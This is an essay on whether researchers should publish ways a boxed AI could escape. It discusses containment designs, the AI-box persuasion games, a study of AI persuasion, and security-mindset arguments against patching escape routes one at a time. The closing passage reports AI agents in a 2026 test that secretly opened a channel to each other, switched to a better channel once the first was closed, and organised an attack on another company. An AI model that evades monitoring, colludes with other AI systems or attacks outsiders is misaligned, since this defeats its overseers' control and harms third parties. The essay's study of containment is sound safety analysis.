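# Should researchers describe how a boxed AI could escape?

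## What a boxed AI is, and why examples of escape are disputed

A boxed AI is an AI system that its developers have isolated so that it can affect the world only through a few controlled channels. A channel is anything that carries information or effects out of the box, such as a screen that someone reads, a file that someone copies to another machine, or a network cable. Many proposals allow only one channel, a text conversation with a single person. If that person can also release the system, they are called the gatekeeper. LessWrong's *AI Boxing*, a wiki entry on a forum that has hosted much of this debate, divides the designer's problem into two parts: stopping the system from acting on the world directly, and stopping it from convincing someone to let it out.

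Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, treat boxing, containment and confinement as the same thing. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2016) distinguishes confinement from containment. Confinement covers measures built into the AI system, such as a metal case that blocks its radio emissions or code that stops it from moving objects, while containment also includes measures in the outside world. Arguments about escape are mostly about the box itself, so the narrower term, confinement, is the relevant one.

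*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) describes an extreme box that seals in the human operator as well as the AI. The operator sits in a glass room surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete shell, another vacuum, and a second concrete shell with a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals). The computer sits in the wall of the inner shell, where the operator can see its screen but cannot take it apart. If the pressure rises in either vacuum during a session, the installation erases the computer's memory and blows itself up. To leave, the operator blocks a laser beam, which ends the session, disarms the explosives and unlocks the doors. The operator is not quite a gatekeeper, because blocking the beam lets out the person and not the AI. Information can still leave the box, however, because the operator remembers what was on the screen.

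A boxed AI is useful only if that last channel stays open. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, grants that developers could bury the computers under metres of concrete and let nobody near them. The AI would then be safe, but nobody could get cures and inventions out of it, which is why people build these systems.

Researchers have had different aims in studying boxes. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, hoped that a more secure box might delay the harm from a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, while people continued to benefit from it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, studied ways to control an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. Babcock and colleagues had a more modest aim. They wanted a place to test systems that nobody yet has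 grounds to trust, while researchers work on giving those systems better goals and a willingness to accept correction. Such tests need a box because developers cannot learn much about how an untrusted system behaves without running it, which is dangerous.

Few of these writers expect a box to contain an AI forever. Babcock and colleagues say containment is not a long-term solution, and *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, takes the same view. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) calls powerful AI systems uncontainable. Developers still run AI agents in isolated test environments, and in 2026 some of those agents escaped. Most participants in the dispute over examples therefore agree that boxes can fail, but disagree about how to say so.

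### How the dispute starts

Suppose a researcher tells a sceptic that a sufficiently capable AI would get out of its box, and the sceptic asks how. She is reluctant to give details, but he presses her, so she gives one example, that the AI might persuade the gatekeeper to release it. He proposes having two gatekeepers, who must both agree before anything leaves the box. She admits that this would help, and he concludes that boxing works.

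Her example is an escape route, a specific way a boxed AI could get past its isolation. His reply is a patch, a fix that closes one named weakness and leaves the rest of the design unchanged. The patch is reasonable, since two gatekeepers are probably harder to persuade than one. But the box may also have a software flaw, or a technician may have misconfigured it, and a second gatekeeper would fix neither problem.

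The exchange is invented, but people were having similar conversations in the 1990s. In December 1998, Brian Atkins asked on a mailing list whether secure containment was possible, and said he found the common claim that an AI would always break out "a little far-fetched". Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998), then an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, replied with a flaw that Sun had announced in its programming language Java. He argued that if a language designed for security still had holes, other software would have them too. He did not offer the flaw as an escape route, and said he could not recall whether an AI could have used it. Patching Java would not have answered his argument, whereas adding a second gatekeeper does seem to answer "it might persuade the gatekeeper".

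A year later, the same back-and-forth ended quite differently. In a reply, Yudkowsky (1999) quoted a message from Ken Clements, who reported that his group had proposed various ways to prevent a runaway AI and had then found a way around every one. They concluded that either nobody could stop such a system or the job needed greater minds than theirs. The anecdote is only a few lines long and doesn't describe the safeguards, but it is relevant because Clements's group, like the invented sceptic, went from example to patch. The group kept going, whereas the sceptic stopped after one round, and it is not obvious that the example stopped him.

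Sceptics also have a fair complaint. The forum post *On thinking about AI risks concretely* describes the loop from their side, in the wider debate about how an AI might kill everyone. Somebody offers a semi-plausible scenario, somebody else explains why it would not work, and the objector is told that they are missing the point. Then the cycle starts again. If a speaker can withdraw every example as merely illustrative once it runs into trouble, no failed example can count against the claim, and listeners who notice this have some reason to distrust it.

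### Three questions that the exchange runs together

By the end of the conversation, the sceptic has a view about whether boxes work. Whether he should have changed his mind is a question about evidence, which is separate from the psychological question of whether he will now overlook other weaknesses. If the researcher had put her example on a public web page, there would also be a question about harm. People who argue over examples often confuse these questions, and so treat an objection about one as an objection about another.

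One good example can establish that there is some way out of a box, but refuting a single example doesn't show that there is none. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a box has twenty independent weaknesses and a capable system has a one-in-twenty chance of exploiting each, the chance that it exploits at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Perfectly patching one weakness lowers that chance to 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. That drop is much too small to justify a sceptic's moving from "probably fails" to "fine".

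That arithmetic assumes the example was one draw from a large pool. If the researcher meant it as the most dangerous route she knew, and it turned out to have an easy fix, then the sceptic has also learned something about the rest of the pool and should shift his view by more than two points. Some fixes also work against a whole class of weaknesses. So an example's value as evidence depends partly on how the speaker chose it, and speakers rarely explain that.

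Examples can also serve to persuade people, which the arithmetic leaves out. Yudkowsky opened a 2002 web page on boxing with a dialogue in which one speaker insists that he could always just say no, and that he can't imagine anything a superhuman mind might tell him that would change this. He concludes that the box is secure because he can't imagine how it would fail. One vivid example might correct this mistake, or he might just decide that he could say no to that one too.

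The psychological question is usually called anchoring, which is misleading. In psychology, anchoring is the pull of a starting number on a later estimate. If someone is asked whether the chance that a given box fails within a year is above or below 1%, and then asked for a best guess, the guess will tend to be nearer to 1% than if the first question had used 50%. The conversation about gatekeepers involves no number, and the fear there is of fixation, which means producing ideas close to an example one has been shown and missing others. The sceptic, having heard about persuasion, might spend the afternoon inventing stricter rules for gatekeepers and never ask who configured the network.

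Anchoring and fixation require different tests. An experiment on anchoring compares people's estimates, while an experiment on fixation has to compare the ideas people come up with, particularly how many kinds, with and without an example. Evidence that seeing a number shifts people's estimates toward it therefore does not show that naming one escape route keeps them from thinking of others. Both effects could occur in one conversation, since a listener who thinks of fewer weaknesses may then underestimate the risk. But when participants in this debate say that an example "anchors" people, they nearly always mean fixation.

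Yudkowsky (2004), in a message to a mailing list on advanced AI, described a similar effect in his own thinking. The more he had to argue against a particular question, he wrote, the more his intellectual focus shifted to that question, "even if it's the wrong question". He counted this among the subtlest biases he struggled with. This is one person's observation about himself, and it concerns questions rather than examples of escape. But if he is right, researchers who keep answering the sceptic's "how exactly?" could also come to think more narrowly.

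The feared harm is that a published description helps a person or an AI system get past a barrier that would otherwise have held. But lists of escape routes have been public for well over a decade. Babcock and colleagues note that Yampolskiy's early work on the confinement problem already analysed a number of possible attacks on a box, including attacks on the people around it. LessWrong also has a short list. Anyone who argues against publishing today therefore has to say what one more description would add. It would probably add nothing for a broad category such as persuasion, but it could add something if it gave a working method against a particular product that its maker has not yet fixed.

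Whether an example of escape is useful and whether it is dangerous to publish are separate questions. An example may be weak evidence and narrow the listener's thinking, yet do no harm in print because everyone has heard it. A detailed account of a real flaw may be excellent evidence but dangerous to publish. Showing that an example is harmless therefore doesn't show that it is useful, and engineers may still need an example that misleads sceptics in conversation.

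### Who hears the example

The advice may also depend on the audience. For the public, the main difficulty is usually that the subject sounds unreal. LessWrong's *AI Risk Concrete Stories* says that people tell such stories to make abstract risks more tangible. Members of the public are not going to design a box, so it may not matter much if one story keeps them from thinking of others, provided they don't assume that rebutting the story also rebuts the risk.

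Box designers, by contrast, already believe that boxes can fail, and they need enough detail to repair theirs. Fixation would harm them the most, because a weakness they never think of stays in the product. But someone who finds a flaw can tell them privately, so what designers need to know does little to determine what anyone should publish.

Outside researchers are needed because designers are poor judges of their own work. Babcock and colleagues cite Schneier's Law, the security maxim that anyone can invent a system they cannot break themselves, and conclude that good security takes time and careful review by many independent experts. Those experts cannot review a private report to the developer unless someone arranges access for them.

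The last audience is AI systems themselves, because developers train them on public text. Babcock and colleagues observed in 2017 that some of what developers know should be kept from the boxed system. A commenter under *On thinking about AI risks concretely* gave three reasons for not discussing how an AI might do damage: he did not want his answers in general circulation, did not want to give them more weight in language models' training data, and did not want more people thinking about them right now. A private warning to a developer would hardly conflict with any of these. His reasons count against publishing openly, and the main problem with doing so is that a post on the open web reaches all four audiences at once.

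Researchers take roughly three positions on how much to say about ways a boxed AI could escape. One is to demonstrate that a box fails and keep the method private, as Yudkowsky did in 2002 when he played a boxed AI in text chats with human gatekeepers and refused to say how he had won. Another is to leave out specific routes and rely on general arguments, such as arguing that any channel that lets people use an AI also lets it do things they do not want. A third is to describe concrete routes, because nobody can check or fix a weakness that nobody has described. The same person can hold more than one of these positions. Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the If Anyone Builds It page, has both withheld his method and argued from channels in general, and someone who wants designers to have every known route in writing can still want that document kept off the open web.

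## The case for showing that a box fails without saying how

Yudkowsky's 2002 game, the AI-box experiment, is the best-known undisclosed demonstration in this debate. In such a demonstration, somebody gets past a barrier and reports having done so, but keeps the method private. People on Yudkowsky's mailing list kept proposing to build an AI and hold it in a box until it convinced them that it was friendly. When he replied that such an AI could talk its way out, they said they couldn't imagine anything even a "transhuman" AI (one smarter than any human) could say that would convince them against their will. In a July 2002 message, Yudkowsky wrote that the point of the experiment was to show that these people were wrong.

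### Two hours in a chat window

*AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) reports two games in which Yudkowsky played the boxed AI and the gatekeeper let him out. It names the gatekeepers as Nathan Russell, who played in March 2002, and David McFadzean, who played in July. Yudkowsky would have paid Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if he was still in the box at the end, and neither gatekeeper had to pay if he let him out. They typed in a private chat channel for at least two hours, and each gatekeeper could resolve beforehand to believe whatever he liked, as firmly as he liked.

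The players had agreed on only two rules in advance, secrecy and the minimum time. After the second game Yudkowsky wrote a full set of rules for future players, and said he had voluntarily followed the AI player's half in both games. The AI player may lie and manipulate inside the game, but he may not offer or threaten anything in the real world. He wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to release him, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release phrase does not count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but he can resist however he wants, including by refusing to argue or by dropping out of character. He has the final say in any dispute about the rules, but he has to play without consulting friends. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can declare that he has supplied one and decide what any test of it finds.

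Under the secrecy rule, neither player may ever reveal anything except the outcome, unless both consent. Yudkowsky said the rule frees the players from worrying about embarrassment over the AI player's trickery or the gatekeeper's obstinacy. He said it also stops skeptics from claiming that the winning argument would not have worked on them, because they do not know what it was. When a member of the mailing list asked to see the transcripts, Yudkowsky refused and called the secrecy "part of the point". He added that he did not want anyone else to know "the human root password", a reference to the password that gives full control of a computer.

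The remark about the password may have been a joke. If he meant it, it doesn't fit well with his later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, where he said he had used no clever trick and had won "the hard way". Without a reusable trick, there is not much of a password to protect, so the case for secrecy rests mainly on how readers would react to a transcript.

According to the same essay, people then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let him out. After checking that they could afford to lose the money, he played three more games. He won the first and lost the next two, which brought his record to three wins and two losses. He then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. He wrote that the later gatekeepers seemed curious rather than sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them, so they were not the people the game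 was designed for. They also stood to lose much more money than Russell and McFadzean. Either difference might explain why he did worse, but five games are too few to tell which.

### The games other people played

Other players took up the game, and one of them, Tuxedage, wrote unusually detailed reports. His *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes a 2013 game in which he played the AI and a user called SoundLogic let him out. SoundLogic had paid $20 to play and owed another $40 if he lost. He wanted to play because he could not imagine what argument might move him, and he saw this as a glaring hole in his knowledge. He put Tuxedage's chance of winning at 1%, then at 10% after hearing stories of earlier games. His estimate of the chance that a superhuman AI would beat him in a similar test rose from 30% before the game to at least 99% afterwards.

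Tuxedage had changed the rules in his own favour. He banned gatekeepers from typing one letter in reply to everything and from browsing other websites while the AI player argued, because he thought both were against the spirit of the game. He then lost his next two games. One was against Alexei, who had complained that it is "not that hard to say no". Alexei played for higher stakes ($300, or $750 if he lost) and got a rule change that let the gatekeeper, instead of the AI player, decide what was true in the imagined world. The other game lasted five hours, against a gatekeeper who stayed anonymous. Both gatekeepers said they had come close to losing. Tuxedage later reported another win and gave his record as three wins and three losses. One of those wins was as gatekeeper, so he had won two of his five games as the AI.

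In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch described letting out Ra, a housemate playing the AI, after about four hours. Datawitch had been so sure of winning that the game hardly seemed worth the time.

These are the famous games, and people probably write up a game because something surprising happened. Tuxedage himself said that people had played many games and that wins for the AI player were the exception. A commenter under Datawitch's post, who had won as gatekeeper, wondered whether people don't report the games that the gatekeeper "predictably" wins. So this record is not a reliable guide to how often the AI player wins. But Yudkowsky set out to refute a claim about whether a gatekeeper could lose at all, not about how often gatekeepers lose.

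### What the secrecy is for

Suppose a gatekeeper says that nobody could talk him into opening the box, and then somebody does. His claim was false, whatever argument persuaded him. Publishing the argument might teach people about persuasion, but as long as he really did open the box, it would not make the refutation stronger.

Russell's loss is less direct evidence about everybody else. It undermines the step from "I can't think of an argument that would move me" to "there isn't one", because Russell had reasoned much the same way, but it doesn't contradict McFadzean's belief about himself. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky compares this to a search, where failing to think of such an argument means only that the brain has not found a path yet. Alexei reached the same view even though he won, writing that not being able to think of an argument that could persuade him was "a terrible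 method" of estimating how likely he was to give in.

Publishing the argument exposes readers to hindsight bias, the tendency to feel, once we know how something turned out, that we would have seen it coming. A reader who opens the transcript of a lost game already knows that the gatekeeper will lose, so he recognises each trap as a trap. When he concludes "I wouldn't have fallen for that", his confidence comes partly from knowing the outcome, which the gatekeeper did not know.

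He may also be right, but that would not help him much. Tuxedage said that a high proportion of his arguments were tailored to SoundLogic, so a stranger might well be unmoved by them. But Tuxedage would have prepared different arguments for the stranger. A commenter on his post pointed out that someone who can defeat one particular tactic comes to think they can defeat the tactician. The sceptic with two gatekeepers makes the same mistake when he patches one escape route and concludes that the box is safe.

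Yudkowsky's advice to people who asked how he had won was "Learn to respect the unknown unknowns." An unknown unknown is something we don't know that we don't know, in this case the argument that the gatekeeper never considered. If Yudkowsky described his argument, readers could think of a reply and feel that they had dealt with the problem. While he withholds it, they have to reckon with all the arguments they haven't thought of. The player who surprised these gatekeepers was only human, so Yudkowsky did not need the stronger claim that people cannot predict a smarter agent's options.

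This is a good argument, but the secrecy has worked less well than it suggests. McFadzean knew that Russell had let Yudkowsky out, but by Yudkowsky's account he still insisted that nothing could persuade him. Alexei made his remark about saying no in response to Tuxedage's win, without having seen the transcript. Under Datawitch's post, one reader offered to bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 that no human could get him to open the box, and another offered similar odds. Since none of them knew the winning argument, they could not claim that it in particular would have failed on them, so they claimed that every argument would. Withholding the method also did not stop other people from inventing one, presumably worse than the one Yudkowsky used. He reports that some decided he must have threatened or bribed the gatekeeper within the game, and he points out that a gatekeeper could easily say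 no to either.

One published win allows a rough comparison with the unpublished ones. In *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, pinkgothic (2015) released the logs of a game in which the gatekeeper had put the chance of losing at 0% and then lost. The first commenter said he would never have done what this gatekeeper did, which is the reaction Yudkowsky had predicted. But he also called the log very convincing, because somebody else would let the AI out. Another reader still couldn't believe the result but accepted that the game was real, which he did not accept of the unpublished ones. A third said that publishing logs does more than withholding them to make an escape seem plausible. These are a handful of comments from people who chose to read a long post, so they can't settle much. Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have minded the publication. pinkgothic had assumed that he would oppose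 it, but withdrew that claim after exchanging emails with him.

### How much should a secret win change a reader's mind?

All this assumes that the reported wins were real. A reader who hears only "I let him out" has to consider that the players may have colluded or that the gatekeeper wasn't really trying.

Some invented numbers show how much a reported win can change a reader's belief. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a skilled persuader can beat a determined gatekeeper. If persuasion can work, the reader expects 60% of games to produce a reported win. If it can't, a reported win can come only from collusion or a half-hearted gatekeeper, and the reader expects one in 5% of games. Now imagine 1,000 cases with one game each. Persuasion can work in 100 of them, and 60 of those produce a report. It can't work in the other 900, but 45 of those produce a report anyway. So 60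 of the 105 reports come from cases where persuasion can work, and a reader who hears of a win should raise the 10% to about 57%.

If collusion or half-heartedness would instead produce a report 30% of the time, the 900 worlds yield 270 reports. Then only 60 of 330 reports come from worlds where persuasion works, so the reader should put the probability that it works at about 18%. A reader who considers 5% and 30% equally likely should use the average, 17.5%, which gives about 28%. Two sensible people could therefore agree about everything except how often such announcements are false and still reach very different conclusions. The transcript would help them estimate that rate, but the secrecy rule keeps them from seeing it.

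More wins add evidence, but less than they may seem to. If two reports were independent, the reader would reach 94% with the lower rate of false reports and 31% with the higher one. Yudkowsky's first two wins were not independent. They had the same AI player and came from the same mailing list, so if one gatekeeper had been willing to exaggerate to help the cause, the other might have been too. The number of games played also matters. Across ten games with a 5% chance of a false report in each, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A report that one gatekeeper out of ten lost is therefore much weaker evidence than a reported loss in a single game chosen beforehand.

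Yudkowsky did not claim more than this arithmetic supports. He sometimes calls the game an experiment, but on his page he describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence" and leaves readers to decide whether anecdotes are better than nothing. On these numbers they clearly are, since even the pessimistic reader nearly doubles an initial estimate of 10%. But that reader still thinks a determined gatekeeper would probably hold out.

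Players can lower the chance of a false report without revealing the method, and some have tried. In his rules, Yudkowsky recommends announcing the game and its stakes in public beforehand, and he leaves it to the gatekeeper to announce a loss. When a list member asked what would stop the AI player from cheating, Yudkowsky answered that the AI player could not cheat without the gatekeeper's consent, and that getting it "shows something in itself". This addresses cheating by one player but not collusion between the two. Hal Finney, a reader of the page, suggested that third parties question the gatekeeper in public before the game and give him reasons to hold firm, so that everyone could see how committed he was. Yudkowsky liked the idea and said he would suggest it next time.

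Tuxedage went further by playing against a gatekeeper he said he did not know and giving the winnings to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported Yudkowsky's work, so that nobody could suspect him of handing the money back. The donation is weaker protection than it looks, because a gatekeeper who approved of the institute would mind losing less. It was more useful that he let the gatekeeper from an earlier game read the logs and confirm that both players had kept to the rules. Datawitch's game had few of these protections. No money was at stake, the players lived together, and they told only a few friends about the game in advance. The author disclosed all of this, so readers can discount the result accordingly.

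A reader of the log can't see why a gatekeeper gave in, though. One commenter on Datawitch's post suspected that gatekeepers lose because they don't much care, or because they want people to take AI safety more seriously. A game at the odds he was offering would do more to remove that suspicion than any transcript, since few people would give up $10,000 to make a point.

### Objections to the test itself

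Critics have also argued that even an honest win would show little, because the rules favour the AI player. Timwi (2011), in *About the AI-Box experiment*, pointed out that if the AI player can declare that he has cured cancer, he can apparently also declare that he has written a text which compels the gatekeeper to open the box, and win within seconds. One reply was that the AI player should get only the powers that both players agree an AI could have, and they disagree about whether an AI could compel the gatekeeper. Yudkowsky's rules already partly address the problem, because the gatekeeper need not care what the AI player claims to have produced, and a release that the gatekeeper did not choose does not count.

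The AI player has other advantages that are harder to dismiss. It faces one gatekeeper, who has to stay and listen. Yudkowsky listed a committee of gatekeepers among the variants others might try, but said he didn't have time to test them himself, so his wins are not direct evidence that two gatekeepers would fail. He also said he had not tried to make the game fair, because finding that the AI had no chance would have been a valid answer to the question. That is reasonable for the claim he was attacking, which was about one person and a text channel, but it gives an engineer no reason to think that a better procedure would also fail.

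A related complaint is that the gatekeeper knows there is no AI. Gatekeepers lose only a few dollars by opening an imaginary box, so they may give in when they would not if opening it might cause a catastrophe. Datawitch answered that the AI player has a much harder job than a real AI would. The player has two hours where a real AI might have months, needs the gatekeeper to release him voluntarily, and has only human abilities. Both points are correct. The first makes winning the game easier than a real escape and the second makes it harder, but nobody knows how large either effect is. Datawitch concluded only that the wins are weak evidence about a real superintelligence, which seems about right.

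Another objection is that outsiders cannot judge a test they cannot see. Timwi suspected that an AI player might win by threatening the gatekeeper in real life. When others pointed out that the rules forbid this, he answered that he could not accept any account of the chat until he had read it. Somebody replied that reading it would not settle the question either, because the players could give him a fake log. They could, but faking two hours of convincing conversation takes more work than faking a one-line announcement, and readers can check a log for signs of a lazy gatekeeper or a broken rule. Players who wanted to keep the log private could still publish a hash commitment (a short code that later proves a document existed unchanged) or show the log to an outside inspector whom both sides trust.

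Secrecy may also deprive real gatekeepers of transcripts that could teach them what to expect. Tuxedage's defeats offer some evidence that such information helps. He had published general advice about his approach, though no transcripts, and the anonymous gatekeeper said he might well have given in without that advice. pinkgothic published partly in the hope that readers would develop "antibodies" to the approach, or at least notice that they had none.

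One reply is that such training prepares a gatekeeper only for the tactics of one human player, and may leave him overconfident against an AI that uses others. pinkgothic accepted this and did not think the training would make boxing safe. The other reply is that publication would change how people play the game. Datawitch said that the conversation would have been different without the expectation of privacy, and a commenter added that a gatekeeper who expects the public to read the log has a strong reason not to give in. Training is still worth something to anyone who must employ gatekeepers. The secrecy rule allows disclosure when both players consent, so an AI company could show its gatekeepers full transcripts without making them public.

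### Measuring persuasion directly

The AI-box experiment is now history, because researchers can test the machines themselves. In 2002 a human had to play the AI because no AI could hold such a conversation, so people had to infer what a cleverer machine might do from what one clever person could do.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The experiments were preregistered, meaning the researchers published their plans before collecting data. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated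 to politics, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

The AI systems beat every group of humans. They moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers did, 5.6 points more than the winners of a persuasion tournament with over a thousand entrants, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. They also beat 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them competed again after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed by 4.1 points. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI's average.

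Stating an opinion requires no sacrifice, so in the fourth experiment participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers, who came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. The fading is less reassuring for a gatekeeper than for a voter, because a gatekeeper who is persuaded even briefly can let the AI out.

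The study weakens one reason for doubting the old game. A sceptic in 2002 could suppose that Yudkowsky was an unusually gifted talker and that no machine would match him for a long time. In text conversations with strangers, at least, current AI systems persuade better than the professionals and champions the researchers tested. But the study does not show that an AI could talk its way out of a box. The participants were paid volunteers with no reason to resist, while a gatekeeper knows who is talking to him and has decided to say no. Moving average opinion by a dozen points is also different from getting one committed person to do what he has sworn not to do.

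Hackenburg and colleagues also got this result without hiding how the AI did it. They published example conversations and the instructions they gave the AI, and they traced its advantage largely to the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation. When they limited it to messages about as short and slow as the debaters' own, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Finding fault with one transcript can't explain away an average over thousands of people, even if a reader thinks none of the conversations would have moved him. Yudkowsky had only single games to report, each of which a reader could pick apart, so he had much more to gain from keeping them secret. Designers could also use the limit on length and speed, though it would not make a gatekeeper safe, because the coached debaters, whom the slowed AI only matched, still moved opinions by 9.7 points.

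## The case for general arguments over lists of escape routes

Limiting how fast a boxed AI can talk would make it less persuasive, but wouldn't stop it from escaping through a software flaw or a badly configured network. Some researchers conclude that listing escape routes and dealing with each in turn is the wrong way to judge whether a box is safe. They think anyone who calls a box safe needs a reason that also covers the routes nobody has thought of, and that a critic can challenge that reason without naming a route.

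Yudkowsky made the fullest case for this in 2017 in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue about computer security published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Amber, a philanthropist who wants a more reliable internet, proposes defences, and Coral, a security professional, explains what is wrong with them. AI comes up only in passing, but Amber reasons much as the sceptic did when he proposed a second gatekeeper.

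### Ordinary paranoia and security mindset

Amber starts by asking why security is a separate problem, since programmers already try to stop their programs from misbehaving. Coral answers by imagining a program that takes in one kilobyte at a time, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program do something its designer did not intend. Someone trying a billion random inputs a second would not hit one of these before the end of the universe. An adversary who understands the program might still find one, because they would not be choosing at random. Years of trouble-free use are therefore poor evidence that a program will withstand someone trying to make it fail, even though they are good evidence that it won't fail by accident.

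Many programmers can imagine such an adversary. They think of an attack, perhaps a strange or clever one, and add a measure to stop it. Yudkowsky calls this ordinary paranoia. Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, used the older term "security mindset" for looking at the world from an attacker's point of view. Yudkowsky uses it for ordinary paranoia plus the rarer skill of finding the assumptions on which a system's safety rests and removing as many as possible.

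Coral's main illustration is a computer that has to check passwords. Somebody might steal the file that holds them, so an ordinary paranoid puts the file in a protected part of the disk. Amber suggests encrypting the file and hiding the key somewhere else, so a thief would have to steal both. Coral objects that the computer still has to decrypt the file whenever it checks a password, and an attacker might trick it into doing so. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled code that is easy to compute from the password and impractical to reverse. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash, so the login screen won't accept anything an attacker reads in the file.

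Amber's measures make it less likely that anyone can read the file. With the hash, the system's safety no longer depends on keeping the file unread. Coral would still protect the file, but only as a second line of defence in case someone breaks the hash.

Coral asks why one shouldn't hide seven keys in seven places, if two hiding places are good. Amber feels this is silly but can't say why. Coral explains that the thefts are not independent. An attacker who has obtained the encrypted file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and will get the other keys the same way. The extra code that hides the keys may also contain the bug that lets the attacker in.

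Suppose a boxed AI must persuade two gatekeepers to get out, and has a 10% chance of persuading each one (the numbers are invented). If the two chances were independent, it would persuade both 1% of the time. But if half of its successes come from arguments that would work on anyone, it will persuade both about 5% of the time. The second gatekeeper would then roughly halve the risk, though the sceptic may have expected it to cut the risk to a tenth.

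Yudkowsky took another case from *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Companies that did not want replies to their automated emails sent them from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Somebody registered the domain and started receiving everything sent back to it, including copies of bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A careful company might have foreseen that some of that mail would be dangerous, or it could have refused to use any domain it did not control, whether or not it saw a danger. "The first way protects you if you're clever; the second way always protects you," according to the post. Buying donotreply.com would have fixed the problem for that domain but not for any other made-up address.

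In an aside, Yudkowsky applies the same thinking to AI. He had suggested measuring how fast an AI improves itself, in case it made a breakthrough overnight while nobody was watching. The person he was talking to thought such a fast gain unlikely, and Yudkowsky replied that designers should not have to guess. The system could suspend itself after improving by more than a set amount and wait for a programmer to check it. He also prefers a list of methods an operator has approved to a list of banned ones. A list of bans protects people only from what its writers thought of, and a list of escape routes has the same defect if the designers only block each one.

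### How much of the whole a list covers

*AI safety mindset*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, compares security with building bridges. A bridge engineer can stop at the first design that stays up, but a security engineer needs one that withstands every possible attack. Even if every attack so far has failed, that is only probabilistic evidence that the next one will fail too. The entry calls the usual mistake "Maginot Syndrome" and likens it to building a gate a hundred metres high in the middle of a desert. Doubling the gate's height does not help, because anyone trying to get past would walk around it.

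A list of escape routes can be useful even if it is incomplete, but how useful depends on how many weaknesses it misses.

Suppose a box has 100 weaknesses, and an adversary has an independent 5% chance of finding each one. The chance that it finds at least one and escapes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If a researcher lists 20 of the weaknesses and the designers patch them all perfectly, the chance of escape falls to 1 − 0.95⁸⁰, or 98.3%, a drop of about one percentage point.

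If the box had only 25 weaknesses, the same 20 patches would lower the chance of escape from 72% to 23%, because they would cover four fifths of the weaknesses instead of one fifth.

The patches make both boxes about 2.8 times as likely to hold, raising the first from 0.6% to 1.7% and the second from 28% to 77%. Yudkowsky made a similar point in the sequel to his dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. If the odds against a project are a million to one, advice that makes success five times as likely still leaves them at 200,000 to one. Designers know how many flaws they have fixed but not how many there were, so they can't tell which of the two boxes they have.

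Marcus Ranum's essay *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* suggests that network security started out like the small box and became like the large one. When people knew of only about 15 ways to break into a network, security staff could practically study and block each one. This became a habit, which Ranum calls "Enumerating Badness". He thinks it stopped making sense around 1992, when the bad things on the internet began to vastly outnumber the good ones.

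The calculation makes simplifying assumptions, and changing them can help either side. A short list may do a lot of good if some weaknesses are easier to find than others. Suppose the 20 on the list each have a 10% chance of discovery and the other 80 each have a 0.5% chance. Patching the list then lowers the chance of escape from 92% to 33%, although it covers only a fifth of the weaknesses. Researchers will tend to list the obvious routes first, so this scenario is plausible if people and AI systems find the same routes easy to discover.

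Patching may do less if the discoveries are not independent, which is Coral's complaint about the seven keys. In the extreme case, a single insight would expose every weakness, and the adversary has a 5% chance of having it. The chance of escape is then 5% before and after the 20 patches.

Removing an assumption can also close weaknesses that nobody has listed. If one change to the design closes 90 of the original 100, the chance of escape falls from 99.4% to 40%. Hashing the passwords is such a change, because it protects them even if someone reads the file in a way that the inventor of hashing never considered.

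Patching may also change what the adversary tries next. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a LessWrong post, describes the idea that an AI whose preferred strategy is blocked will often choose the most similar one still available, which may be just as dangerous. In the box with 100 weaknesses, patching one might then make the AI more likely to try a similar one.

Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker in Hell* that in 2026, AI agents at OpenAI found a way to communicate during a test they were supposed to take separately. In June OpenAI noticed unusual traffic and shut the channel down, but did not work out what was going on. In July the agents found a better channel and used it to organise an attack on another company, Hugging Face. Closing the first channel did not keep the agents apart. But OpenAI had closed it without understanding it, so the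 episode also supports investigating each failure more thoroughly, which means describing it in detail.

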